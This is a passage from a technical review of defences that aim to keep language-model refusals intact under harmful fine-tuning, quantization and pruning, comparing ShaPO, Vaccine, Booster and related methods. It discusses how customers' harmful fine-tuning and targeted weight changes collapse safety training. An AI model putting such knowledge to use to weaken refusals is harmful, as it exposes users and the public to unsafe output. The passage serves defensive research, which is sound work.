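A perturbed ShaPO step takes two passes, like a SAM step, but computes the shift from the selected weights $\theta_S$ alone:

$$\hat\epsilon_S = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta_S} L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_S} L(\theta)\rVert}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta + \hat\epsilon_S)$$

ShaPO perturbs 1% of the neurons but trains the whole model, because the second gradient covers every weight. Only every fifth step uses the perturbed gradient, but training LLaMA-3-8B still took nearly twice as long as with DPO.

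In the token-level version, ShaPO-T, $L$ is the DPO loss or one of its variants. The reward-level version, ShaPO-R, brings in a separate reward model, which gives each reply a safety score $R$. The scores of the preferred reply $y^w$ and the rejected reply $y^l$ determine a target probability $t$, and the loss compares it with $q$, the probability that the model being trained assigns to the same preference:

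$$t = \sigma\big(\beta_r[R(y^w) - R(y^l)]\big), \qquad L_{\text{RM}} = -\big[t\log q + (1-t)\log(1-q)\big]$$

The experiments use $\beta_r = 10$, so a score gap of 0.1 gives a target of 0.73 and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.993. A large gap therefore acts almost like an ordinary label, while a small one influences the model only weakly.

As written, this loss doesn't depend on which reply people preferred. Swapping the two replies turns $t$ into $1-t$ and $q$ into $1-q$, which leaves the loss the same. In one of the paper's main tests, Yang and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the preference labels before training two smaller models, and ShaPO-R had the highest win rate at every noise level. Replacing the labels with a reward model's scores would produce that result with or without a flat loss.

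### Results, and how much the perturbation contributes

Yang and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and tested on held-out prompts from the same dataset and on four other collections of harmful prompts: Do-Not-Answer, HarmBench, HH-RLHF and SaladBench. Two classifiers, MD-Judge and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, scored the replies. The table gives the ASR under MD-Judge for the training dataset and the average over both classifiers for the other four.

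| Training method | LLaMA-3-8B, same dataset | LLaMA-3-8B, other datasets | Qwen2.5-7B, same dataset | Qwen2.5-7B, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.54% | 46.27% | 32.21% | 23.02% |
| DPO | 26.57% | 22.85% | 20.55% | 14.39% |
| Dr.DPO | 4.39% | 2.09% | 2.01% | 1.05% |
| ShaPO-T | 2.76% | 1.37% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| ShaPO-R | 1.13% | 0.70% | 1.13% | 0.55% |

Most of ShaPO's apparent reduction in harmful replies, more than 90% compared with DPO, comes from Dr.DPO, a DPO variant that guards against errors in the preference data and doesn't perturb weights. In the paper's ablations, ShaPO-R had an ASR of 16.32% on the training dataset with plain DPO as its base, and reached the 1.13% in the table only with Dr.DPO. ShaPO-T scored 27.32% with plain DPO, so its 2.76% must also depend on a stronger base objective, almost certainly Dr.DPO.

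The fair comparison for the headline figures is therefore with Dr.DPO. On LLaMA-3-8B, ShaPO-T lowered the ASR on the training dataset from 4.39% to 2.76%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 798 prompts, on which harmful replies would have fallen from 35 to 22. That reduction is worthwhile if it holds up, but it is far less than tenfold. None of the metrics measures refusals of harmless requests, so some of the lowest figures could reflect a general tendency to refuse.

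An ablation on LLaMA-3-8B isolates the choice of weights. It keeps the plain DPO loss throughout and changes only which weights the shift can reach:

| Weights perturbed | Same dataset, MD-Judge | Other datasets, MD-Judge | Other datasets, NVIDIA judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 26.57% | 28.78% | 16.91% |
| Random neurons | 26.89% | 28.56% | 16.87% |
| All | 25.56% | 26.83% | 15.12% |
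| Selected neurons | 27.32% | 26.31% | 14.12% |

On the four other datasets, perturbing the selected neurons lowered the ASR under MD-Judge by 2.47 percentage points, about a twelfth of its starting value. Perturbing all the weights lowered it by 1.95 points and required no probe. On the training dataset, perturbing the selected neurons did slightly worse than no perturbation, by about six replies out of 798. Each result is a single figure with no spread across training runs, so the half-point advantage of selected neurons over all weights might disappear if the models were retrained.

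The ablation supports the probe in one respect. Perturbing random neurons barely helped, while perturbing selected ones worked at least as well on unfamiliar prompts as perturbing the entire model. The ASR on the other datasets fell as Yang and colleagues enlarged the set from 0.01% to 1% of neurons, then rose as they enlarged it further.

The experiments with the reward model give a more favourable estimate of the perturbation's effect. On the four other datasets, adding the reward model to DPO cut the ASR under MD-Judge from 28.78% to 17.33%, and adding the perturbation cut it further to 15.98%. With Dr.DPO, the same two steps cut it from 3.72% to 2.25% and then to 1.30%. The perturbation therefore removed about 8% of the remaining harmful replies with DPO and 42% with Dr.DPO. Perturbing the weights may help more once a model already refuses reliably, but one pair of comparisons is weak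 evidence for that.

### Lower curvature in safer models

Plain DPO lowered the largest curvature on LLaMA-3-8B from 25.23 to 14.95. It was 9.50 after Dr.DPO and 6.25 after ShaPO-T. Yang and colleagues take this decline across methods as evidence that flatter models are safer.

But the four models differ in much more than flatness. Their win rates, the share of replies that GPT-4.1-mini preferred to the dataset's own preferred reply, were 42.8%, 69.2%, 82.5% and 85.5%. The last figure matches the headline ShaPO-T model, so its curvature should again be compared with Dr.DPO's. Dr.DPO has no flatness term, yet it accounts for 5.45 of the 8.70 points of curvature between DPO and ShaPO-T. Under the constant-curvature estimate of how far weights can move before refusals fail, the drop from 9.50 for Dr.DPO to 6.25 for ShaPO-T lengthens the safe distance by a factor of $\sqrt{9.50/6.25} \approx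 1.23$, compared with 1.5 when the baseline is plain DPO.

Even that smaller change might come from higher confidence, which Singh and colleagues described as a spurious route, rather than from a smoother network. The DPO loss's curvature with respect to the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 0.25 when that quantity is 0 and 0.105 when it is 2, so any method that widens the gap between safe and harmful replies automatically lowers this part of the curvature. Yang and colleagues report that the gap grew most under ShaPO. Comparing models with equal gaps, or equal ASRs, would separate the two explanations.

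Luo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with logits-SAM, using two training runs that differed only in the perturbation of the output layer. They trained Mistral-7B on general preferences rather than refusals. The perturbation reduced the trace of the Hessian, which sums the curvature over all directions, from 13,370 to 11,860. This 11% reduction is much smaller than the drops in $\lambda_{\max}$ above, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

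For compression, the larger gap is that Yang and colleagues report no results for a quantized or pruned model. Their experiments cover unfamiliar harmful prompts and mislabelled training data, neither of which changes the weights after training.

### Perturbing activations: Vaccine and Targeted Vaccine

The other main approach came from work on a different threat, harmful fine-tuning. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and a small share of harmful examples can undo much of the refusal training. In 2024, several groups looked for ways to train refusals that would survive this. The company has to do this training before it sees any customer's data, much as a developer who publishes a model has to prepare it before anyone compresses it.

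Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, attributed the damage from harmful fine-tuning to "harmful embedding drift", which they measured as how far the outputs of a model's attention layers on the original safety examples moved after fine-tuning. The drift was larger when the fine-tuning set contained more harmful data. If fine-tuning adds $\Delta$ to a weight matrix $W$, then an input $x$ produces $Wx + \Delta x$ instead of $Wx$, so the drift is $\Delta x$.

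Vaccine simulates the drift directly. If $e_l$ is the output of layer $l$ and there are $n$ layers, its objective is

$$\min_\theta \;\max_{\lVert(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n)\rVert\le\rho}\; L_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta;\; e_1+\epsilon_1,\,\dots,\,e_n+\epsilon_n\big)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the NLL of safe replies to harmful requests. As in SAM, one pass finds the gradient, this time with respect to the activations, and a second pass trains the model with the worst-case shift in place. All the layers share one radius, so the layers with the largest gradients get the largest shifts.

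Vaccine gave a modest benefit. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on safe replies, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of classifying film reviews. When 5% of those examples were harmful, the ASR (which these papers call the harmful score) was 52.6% after ordinary safety training and 42.8% after Vaccine. With 20% harmful examples, the figures were 60.0% and 56.6%. The baseline was weak, since the ordinary model's ASR was 48.6% even after fine-tuning on harmless data alone. Making the shifts larger by raising $\rho$ from 2 to 10 lowered the ASR from 49.0% to 44.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on film reviews from 93.6% to 89.0%.

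Perturbing every layer turned out to be wasteful. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, applied the shifts to the first few layers of Llama-2-7B and gradually included more. The ASR after harmful fine-tuning was lowest, at 14.6%, with about 20 layers, and rose to 23.75% with all 32. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful data. Their method, T-Vaccine, uses those gradients to pick a random set $S$ of layers at each step:

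$$\min_{\theta_S}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon_S\rVert\le\rho}\; L_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta;\; e_l+\epsilon_l \text{ for } l\in S\big), \qquad \Pr(l) \propto \lVert\nabla_{e_l} h\rVert$$

Here $h$ is the harmful loss, the NLL of harmful replies to harmful requests. A layer is more likely to enter $S$ if small changes in its output would strongly affect how probable those replies are.

With eight layers perturbed per step, T-Vaccine had an average ASR of 19.8% across five fine-tuning sets with different shares of harmful data, compared with 28.0% for Vaccine and 39.5% for ordinary safety training. Accuracy on the customer's task was about two points lower than with ordinary training, a drop similar to Vaccine's. However, T-Vaccine also freezes the layers outside $S$ at each step, so the lower ASR can't all be credited to better-aimed perturbations.

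The ShaPO and T-Vaccine results both suggest that perturbing a well-chosen part of the network can work as well as perturbing all of it, but they differ on how much the choice matters. In the ShaPO ablation, selecting neurons gained half a point over perturbing everything, while moving from Vaccine to T-Vaccine gained eight points. The difference may come from the threat, since harmful fine-tuning does far more damage than a change of test prompts and leaves more for a defence to prevent.

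### Simulating a harmful step: Booster

Booster, another method from 2024, works on weights but perturbs them in a different direction. SAM moves the weights to where refusals become less likely. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, move them to where harmful replies become more likely, as an attacker's fine-tuning would, and penalize the progress that this step makes:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[\,h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla h(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

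The bracketed term is the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step of length $\alpha$. If this drop is small, a real attacker should need many more steps.

A second-order expansion shows what this flattens. With $c$ as the curvature of $h$ along its own gradient,

$$h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\frac{\nabla h}{\lVert\nabla h\rVert}\right) \approx \alpha\lVert\nabla h\rVert - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,c$$

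so the penalty falls when the harmful loss becomes less steep, but also when it becomes more curved. Take a slope of 2, a curvature of 10 and $\alpha = 0.1$. The simulated step lowers the harmful loss by $0.2 - 0.05 = 0.15$. Doubling the curvature reduces the drop to 0.10, which Booster's objective counts as an improvement. SAM's objective would count higher curvature in the safety loss as a fault.

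The slope dominates when $\alpha$ is small. Booster drops the second-derivative terms from its gradient, as SAM does, and adds $\lambda[\nabla h(\theta) - \nabla h(\theta')]$ to the ordinary safety gradient, where $\theta'$ is the model after the simulated step. To first order, this equals $\lambda\alpha H_h\nabla h/\lVert\nabla h\rVert$, where $H_h$ is the Hessian of $h$, the loss on harmful replies. SAM's extra term has the same form, with $\rho$ in place of $\lambda\alpha$ and the safety loss in place of $h$. Booster is therefore close to applying SAM's correction to $h$.

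Booster worked much better than Vaccine against the attack it simulates. Across five fine-tuning sets for Llama-2-7B, with between 0% and 20% harmful examples, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 33.6% after ordinary safety training, 28.2% after Vaccine and 10.9% after Booster. But when the fine-tuning set grew from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, a tenth of them harmful, Booster's ASR rose from 8.3% to 50.9%, compared with 75.3% for ordinary safety training.

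The results also depended heavily on the size of the simulated step. The ASR was 8.3% at $\alpha = 0.1$ but 72.4% at $\alpha = 0.5$, far worse than with no defence. Huang and colleagues suggest that large steps make training unstable and no longer resemble real fine-tuning. Raising the radius to cover large compression errors could cause the same problem.

### Combining the two in 2026

Vaccine and Booster perturb different things, so it is natural to combine them. The Booster paper tested the combination with only 500 examples for safety training. Averaged over uploads of different sizes, the ASR was 62.1% with Vaccine, 45.1% with Booster and 41.2% with both.

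Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, returned to the idea with a method called VaccineBooster. Its update is

$$g_{\text{final}} = g_s + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde g_h)$$

where $g_s$ is the safety gradient with shifted activations, and $g_h$ and $\tilde g_h$ are the gradients of the harmful loss before and after a simulated harmful step. Unlike Vaccine, it gives every attention layer a shift of the full length $\rho$. Over 32 layers, the combined shift is $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7, times as long as Vaccine's at the same $\rho$.

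They trained Llama-2-7B with each method, fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples and asked it ten harmful questions:

| Method | Refusals after the attack | OpenAI moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation shifts only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Simulated harmful step only | 50% | 0.401 |
| Both | 20% | 0.315 |

Akram and colleagues see a possible trade-off, in which activation shifts make the content less harmful while the simulated step preserves explicit refusals. They call this only an observed pattern, and the evidence can't support much more. With ten questions, the refusal rates amount to three, five and two refusals. A second run of the combined method gave a refusal rate of 40% instead of 20%, with a moderation score of 0.329. The moderation score fell to 0.221 when they doubled $\rho$ from 2 to 4, which is better evidence that activation shifts affect content.

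Another doubt is that the second row of the table may describe something close to ordinary safety training. Akram and colleagues set $\lambda$, the setting for the simulated step, to 0.001, while the default in the original Booster experiments was 5. In those experiments, reducing $\lambda$ to 0.1 had already raised the ASR to 25.6%, and 0.001 is a hundred times smaller. Akram and colleagues didn't test a model without a defence, so their results can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

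### Why robustness to rounding may differ

These defences all target changes that differ in form from those compression makes, so there is some reason to doubt that their protection carries over. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. As the table shows, rounding differs from the threats these methods simulate even more than attacks from another stage do.

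| Method | What it shifts in training | Compression errors it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SAM on all weights | Every trained weight, along the loss gradient | Errors longer than $\rho$ |
| ShaPO | Value vectors of 1% of neurons | Errors in all other weights |
| Logits-SAM | The output layer | Errors in every layer below |
| Vaccine | Activations in all layers | Activation errors longer than $\rho$ |
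| T-Vaccine | Activations in sampled layers | Errors in rarely sampled layers |
| Booster | Weights, towards harmful replies | Errors in most other directions |

ShaPO perturbs only a small set of weights, but this is less of a weakness than it looks. Suppose rounding errors were independent and equally large in every weight. The loss would then change by roughly $g\cdot\Delta$, the dot product of the gradient and the rounding error, and each group of weights would contribute to the variance of that change in proportion to its squared gradient. If the top 1% of neurons holds 90% of the gradient's length, those neurons contribute 81% of the variance. They would also contain less than a tenth of the error's length, because length grows with the square root of the number of weights. A given perturbation radius would therefore cover more of the relevant error.

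That calculation assumes that the errors behave like random noise, but the real rounding errors in Kaya's experiments did not. It also assumes that the gradient stays concentrated in the neurons that the probe chose before training. A simple test would be to round only the selected neurons, then only the others, and compare the change in refusals.

Activation shifts resemble compression more closely. A rounding error $\Delta$ in a weight matrix changes the layer's output by $\Delta x$, just as fine-tuning does. A model that keeps refusing under every activation shift up to $\rho$ would therefore tolerate any weight error that produces shifts within that limit. It would also tolerate activation rounding, which would be useful for W4A4. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu et al.) found that noise in either the activations or the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its ASR, a sensitivity that this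 training could reduce.

Rounding disturbs all the layers at once, and errors from early layers pass through the later ones, so Vaccine's single radius has to cover the combined length of the errors in every layer. Like SAM, Vaccine estimates the worst shift with one gradient step, so it can miss a more damaging one. T-Vaccine concentrates on the layers where harmful fine-tuning would make the fastest progress, which may not be the layers where rounding damages refusals most.

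Booster looks the least suited to compression because it simulates harmful fine-tuning, which follows the gradient of the harmful loss. Quantization does not follow that gradient. If an error had random signs across a billion weights, its component along any one direction would typically be about 1/30,000 of its length. Real rounding errors are not random, but the rounding formula does not favor changes that make harmful replies more likely. Booster's training also covered far fewer weights than a quantizer changes, because Huang and colleagues trained only small added matrices, known as LoRA adapters, and left the original weights unchanged.

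Huang and colleagues found that, before any attack, a Booster-trained model had a lower harmful loss than an ordinary one, meaning it gave harmful replies a higher probability. That loss then fell slowly during the attack, as they intended. But quantization changes the weights only once, so for a model that faces only rounding, the starting gap between the refusal and the harmful reply may matter more than how slowly further training would close it.

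## How large compression errors are beside the perturbations used in training

The flatness argument guarantees a low safety loss only for errors no longer than the perturbation radius $\rho$. Rounding a large model to 4 bits moves its weights thousands of times further than that. But length is a poor way to compare the two shifts, because SAM puts its whole shift into the one direction that seems to raise the loss most, while rounding spreads its error over billions of directions.

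### A worked example

If the weights of an 8-billion-weight model follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, the largest and smallest weights in a group of 128 lie about 5.2 standard deviations apart on average, so a typical group spans 0.104. Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, rounded each weight of a much smaller model to the nearest of 16 levels in groups of this size. Here, the 16 levels would divide the span into 15 equal steps, so the step $s$ would be about 0.007.

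An error is roughly as likely to fall at any point between $-s/2$ and $s/2$, and the mean square of such an error is $s^2/12$. With $n$ weights, the typical (root-mean-square) error $e$ and the length of the whole error vector are therefore

$$e = \frac{s}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.0020, \qquad \lVert\Delta\rVert = e\sqrt{n} \approx 180$$

The weight vector has a length of about 1,790, so rounding moves the model by a tenth of its own length.

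To delete half of these weights by magnitude, the threshold has to equal the median absolute weight, which is $a = 0.674$ standard deviations, or 0.0135. If $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density, the deleted half holds this share of the squared length of the weight vector:

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2} = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2a\,\varphi(a) \approx 0.071$$

Averaged over all the weights, that is a typical error of $0.02\sqrt{0.071} \approx 0.0053$, and a length near 480.

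| Change to the weights | Typical size per weight | Length | Multiple of $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM shift, $\rho = 0.05$ | 0.0000006 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 8-bit rounding | 0.00012 | 10 | 200 |
| 4-bit rounding | 0.0020 | 180 | 3,600 |
| Pruning half by magnitude | 0.0053 | 480 | 9,600 |

The Gaussian assumption is only roughly right, but no plausible correction would bring 180 close to 0.05. Armstrong found that the excess kurtosis of the weights in Pythia-160m, a measure of extreme values that is zero for a Gaussian, climbed to 27.9 during training and ended at 3.3. If one extreme weight stretched a group's range to −0.05 to 0.2, the group's typical error would be 0.0048 instead of 0.0020. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) describes how some quantizers avoid this by rotating the weights to make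 them nearly Gaussian before rounding.

### A long error can be short in every direction

The error moves the model along any fixed unit vector $u$ in weight space by $u \cdot \Delta = \sum_i u_i\Delta_i$. If the entries of $\Delta$ are independent with mean zero, this sum has variance $e^2\sum_i u_i^2 = e^2$. The typical movement is therefore 0.002, which is 25 times smaller than $\rho$, however many weights the model has. This also applies to the direction of the gradient and the most curved direction, provided the error is unrelated to them.

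The length of a compression error alone is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's behavior. The 8-bit error in the table is about 200 times as long as SAM's default shift. Yet Kaya found that 8-bit copies of three chat models assigned almost the same likelihood to reference text as the originals, and none had a significant change in refusal after correction for multiple tests.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random and worst-case weight shifts of equal length. They found that Qwen2.5-7B stayed safe on at least 90% of a set of plain harmful requests, on average, under Gaussian noise of 0.003 per weight. Over the model's 7.6 billion weights, this noise has a length of about 260. Elsewhere they report that noise of 0.01 left safety unchanged in most random directions, so the limit is uncertain. The example's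 rounding error is below both noise levels, and its pruning error is between them. But when Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, the safety score and all the capability scores collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

They also derive a guarantee for shifts in any direction, which shows how far apart the two cases are. It applies to a model with random noise added to its weights. If that noisy model is safe 90% of the time at noise 0.003, the theorem ensures that it stays safe at least half the time only for further shifts up to

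$$0.003 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 0.0038$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative Gaussian distribution. This is less than a tenth of SAM's default radius. The model tolerates a typical shift of length 260, but nothing guarantees that it tolerates a carefully chosen shift of length 0.004.

For the same reason, raising $\rho$ to 180 would not fix the mismatch. SAM would then move the weights by 180 along the gradient, while random rounding moves them by 0.002 in that direction. This would train the model to withstand an error that compression is extremely unlikely to produce.

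Refusals could depend on many directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a random shift has only about $d/n$ of its squared length in any fixed set of $d$ perpendicular directions. The movement within that set is then $e\sqrt d$. In the example, this reaches 0.05 when $d$ is 625, so even a random error can exceed $\rho$ within a modest number of sensitive directions.

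All of this assumes that the error is unrelated to the directions that most affect the loss. A random error has a cosine of about 1/89,000 with the gradient. If a real error had a cosine of 0.01, it would still be nearly perpendicular to the gradient, but it would move the weights 1.8 along it, about 900 times as far as a random error would. Springer and colleagues point to pruning experiments in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect. They argue that fine-tuning updates are also too structured to be treated as random.

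Rounding does not use the gradient, so its errors are less likely to align with the gradient than fine-tuning updates are. However, *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a small error that aligns with the activations a task produces can do more damage than a larger one that does not. A compressed model can therefore perform well on ordinary text and badly on harmful requests.

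### Average curvature and worst curvature

To turn the size of an error into a change in loss, expand the loss around the trained weights:

$$L(\theta+\Delta) \approx L(\theta) + g\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

The last term is $\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}\Delta_i\Delta_j$. For independent errors with mean zero, the slope term $g\cdot\Delta$ averages to zero, and so does every product $\Delta_i\Delta_j$ of two different errors. Each remaining product $\Delta_i^2$ averages to $e^2$. This leaves

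$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+\Delta)\big] - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^2\,\text{tr}(H)$$

where the trace $\text{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, and equally the sum of the curvatures in all perpendicular directions. The theorem from Springer and colleagues gives the same result, and *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the equivalent for noise added to a model's output scores.

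With $e = 0.002$, the expected rise in the loss is two millionths of the trace, or about 0.02 for a trace of 10,000. If rounding errors in Mistral-7B were as large as in the example, logits-SAM's 11% reduction of the trace would lower the expected rise in the model's preference loss from 0.027 to 0.024.

SAM's bound contains $\lambda_{\max}$ instead of the trace. *HeRo-Q* (2026) applies the same worst-case reasoning to quantization. Near a minimum,

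$$L(\theta+\Delta) - L(\theta) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

to second order. For an error of length 180, the right-hand side is about 16,000 times $\lambda_{\max}$. Even the 6.2 that Yang and colleagues measured after ShaPO would allow a rise of 100,000. By comparison, a model that guessed uniformly among 128,000 tokens would have an NLL of only 11.8 per token. The bound is correct, but it excludes nothing.

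The two measures of curvature can rank models in opposite orders. For example, one model might have a curvature of 100 along each of ten directions and be flat along all others, while another has a curvature of 1 along each of 100,000 directions.

| | Largest curvature | Trace | Worst rise at $\rho = 0.05$ | Expected rise from random 4-bit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few steep directions | 100 | 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
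| Many gentle directions | 1 | 100,000 | 0.00125 | 0.2 |

The second model is a hundred times flatter by SAM's standard, but random rounding raises its loss a hundred times more than the first model's. SAM's standard and the expected rise from rounding rank models the same way only if the ratio of the trace to $\lambda_{\max}$ is similar across them. When that ratio is $(\rho/e)^2 = 625$, the worst rise in loss within $\rho$ equals the expected rise from rounding. Above 625, rounding raises the loss more on average than the shift SAM trains against.

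Armstrong asserts that a model can have a $\lambda_{\max}$ near zero and still degrade catastrophically at 4 bits. The paper reports no curvature measurements to support this, but a large trace could cause such degradation.

SAM may still help, since training that lowers the largest curvature could also lower many smaller ones, but this has to be measured. If SAM halved one curvature of 15 and left the rest unchanged in a model with a trace of 10,000, the expected damage from rounding would fall by less than 0.1%.

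### How far a safe radius reaches

Yang and colleagues derive their safe distance, $\delta \approx \sqrt{2(\tau - L(\theta))/\lambda_{\max}}$, from the same worst-case bound, where $\tau$ is the danger level for the safety loss. Because of the square root, halving the largest curvature, $\lambda_{\max}$, lengthens the radius by only 41%. With a margin $\tau - L$ of 0.1, cutting $\lambda_{\max}$ from 10 to 5 extends the radius from 0.14 to 0.20. For the radius to reach 180, $\lambda_{\max}$ would have to fall to about six millionths, which takes 21 halvings from 10.

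Such a radius is very conservative. *Astro* (2026), which uses a similar bound to design a quantization method, describes the region where the loss stays acceptable as an ellipsoid stretched far out along the flat directions. The safe radius describes a ball that fits inside it. For random errors, the trace gives a more useful radius:

$$\delta_{\text{typical}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,(\tau - L(\theta))\,n}{\text{tr}(H)}}$$

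With the same margin and a trace of 10,000, the typical radius is 400. A random error the length of the 4-bit rounding error would stay within it on average, but one the length of the pruning error would not. Halving the trace would increase the typical radius to about 570, enough to cover both.

ShaPO narrows the gap differently, by using a version of the bound that depends only on the curvature within the selected neurons. In LLaMA-3-8B, the value vectors of 1% of the neurons hold about 19 million weights. A typical error of 0.002 in each weight gives an error vector with a length of about 9. With a curvature of 6.2 and a margin of 0.1, the safe radius is 0.18, so the error is about 50 times the safe radius instead of 1,000 times. However, this bound does not cover damage from errors in the other 99% of the neurons or in the attention weights.

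### Pruning moves every deleted weight towards zero

The weights determine the error exactly in both rounding and pruning, so neither error is random. But rounding moves about as many weights up as down, and the resulting error looks much like noise. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compared rounding with random noise in a model with 0.6 billion weights. Rounding to 4 bits set 16% of the weights to exactly zero, yet the sum of the squared weights rose by 1.3%. Random noise of matched size raised it by 1.2%.

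Magnitude pruning always moves a weight towards zero. Every nonzero entry of $\Delta$ is $-w_i$, so the error has a built-in relationship to the weights:

$$\Delta\cdot\theta = -\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

In the example, the pruning error moves the model by about 130 in the direction that shrinks all the weights together, whereas a random error of the same length would move it by 0.005 in that direction. Treating pruning error as random can therefore be badly wrong, although uniform shrinkage may do little harm in a network whose layers rescale their inputs.

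The relationship matters more when many small weights contribute to the same sum. Suppose a unit detects harmful requests by adding up 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01. Each input equals 1 when the request is harmful, so the total is 10. Independent rounding errors of 0.002 in the weights change the total by about 0.06, because most of them cancel. Pruning with a threshold of 0.0135 deletes all 1,000 weights and reduces the total to zero.

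Malinovskii and colleagues offer a way to compare errors of different kinds. Their "linearity theorem" states that, for small enough errors, the rise in a model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) is approximately

$$\sum_l \alpha_l\, t_l^2, \qquad t_l^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta_l\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert^2}$$

where $t_l^2$ is the squared error in layer $l$ relative to that layer's squared weights, and $\alpha_l$ measures how sensitive the model is to errors there. The relative squared error is about 0.01 for 4-bit rounding in the example and 0.071 for pruning, so the formula predicts about seven times as much damage from pruning.

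That prediction requires the slope term to vanish. Malinovskii and colleagues note that it vanishes on average if the compression is unbiased, meaning that each compressed weight equals the original on average. If the compression is biased, the trained model must be at a minimum for the term to vanish. A quantizer that rounds up or down at random, with the right probabilities, can be unbiased, but magnitude pruning can't because it sets the same small weights to zero every time. The theorem also assumes that the curvature is about the same in every direction within a layer, which rules out the cooperating weights in the example above.

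### First-order and second-order damage

The slope term $g\cdot\Delta$ describes first-order damage from the error $\Delta$, and the curvature term $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$ describes second-order damage. Doubling the error doubles the first and quadruples the second. Reversing the error's sign turns first-order damage into an improvement but doesn't change second-order damage.

*Align, Then Correct* (2026) explains that quantization methods usually assume the model has converged, so the gradient is near zero and only the curvature term matters. A small error does not make this assumption true. *BARQ* (2026) points out that shrinking the error controls the terms beyond second order but doesn't remove the gradient term.

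There are good reasons to expect a slope in the safety loss. If a developer trains on a mixture, the gradient of the whole mixture can be zero while its parts pull in opposite directions:

$$\nabla L_{\text{help}}(\theta) = -\lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

At such a minimum, an error that slightly improves helpfulness can make refusals less likely in proportion to the error's size. The gradients of individual prompts can cancel in the same way, so an error might raise the loss on one jailbreak by 0.3 and lower it on another by 0.3, leaving the average unchanged.

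When the NLL of every training refusal is almost zero, each of those prompts has a small gradient, and this problem largely disappears for them. It remains for new prompts, whose losses training never minimized. It also remains for the model's decisions. Let $m$ be the margin by which the score of a refusal's first token exceeds that of a compliant one. To first order, compression changes it by

$$\nabla m\cdot\Delta$$

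Nothing in training pushes $\nabla m$ to zero. *QuantiBias* (2026), which studies how quantization affects social bias, uses this expression for decision margins in general. With random errors, the change averages about zero and has a standard deviation of $e\lVert\nabla m\rVert$. If $\nabla m$ has a length of 500, the typical change in the example is 1. A refusal with a margin of 5 is then quite safe, but almost a third of random errors would undo one with a margin of 0.5.

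Even if the effects of random errors average zero, a compressed model contains one particular error, whose effect may not be zero. When Kaya added six different random errors to Llama-3.2-3B, each about as large as its 4-bit error, compliance with jailbreaks changed by between −7.3 and +6.5 percentage points, with an average change of −1.1. Sampling noise accounts for some of that spread, but first-order damage would produce this pattern.

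Kaya found that refusal changed almost linearly as the real rounding error was scaled, which suggests first-order damage. The loss on ordinary replies, which Kaya measured as the NLL per token of each original model's own answers to harmless prompts, rose faster than linearly. Doubling the rounding error increased the rise in this loss from 0.038 to 0.224 in Llama-3.2-3B, and from 0.144 to 0.855 in Qwen2.5-3B. Both increases are about sixfold, whereas first-order damage would give twofold and purely second-order damage fourfold.

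Armstrong's results on Pythia-160m also fit second-order damage to the overall loss. At the end of training, 4-bit rounding raised the model's perplexity by 517% and 8-bit rounding by 0.79%. These are rises of 1.82 and 0.0079 in the loss, a ratio of about 230. The 8-bit steps were at most 17 times finer, so first-order damage could explain a ratio of up to 17 and second-order damage one of up to 289. Armstrong calls the gap a difference in kind and attributes it to the coarse 4-bit grid, but ordinary second-order growth could account for most of it.

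If this division holds more widely, lower curvature would protect general quality more than it would protect refusals on unfamiliar prompts. Those refusals need large margins relative to $\lVert\nabla m\rVert$. SAM's slope penalty could help by making the safety loss less steep, but it acts on the average loss over a batch of training prompts, and the improvement would have to carry over to unfamiliar ones.

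### Where the estimates break down

The expansion describes the loss close to the trained weights, and 180 is not close. *BARQ* bounds everything beyond second order by

$$\frac{K}{6}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^3$$

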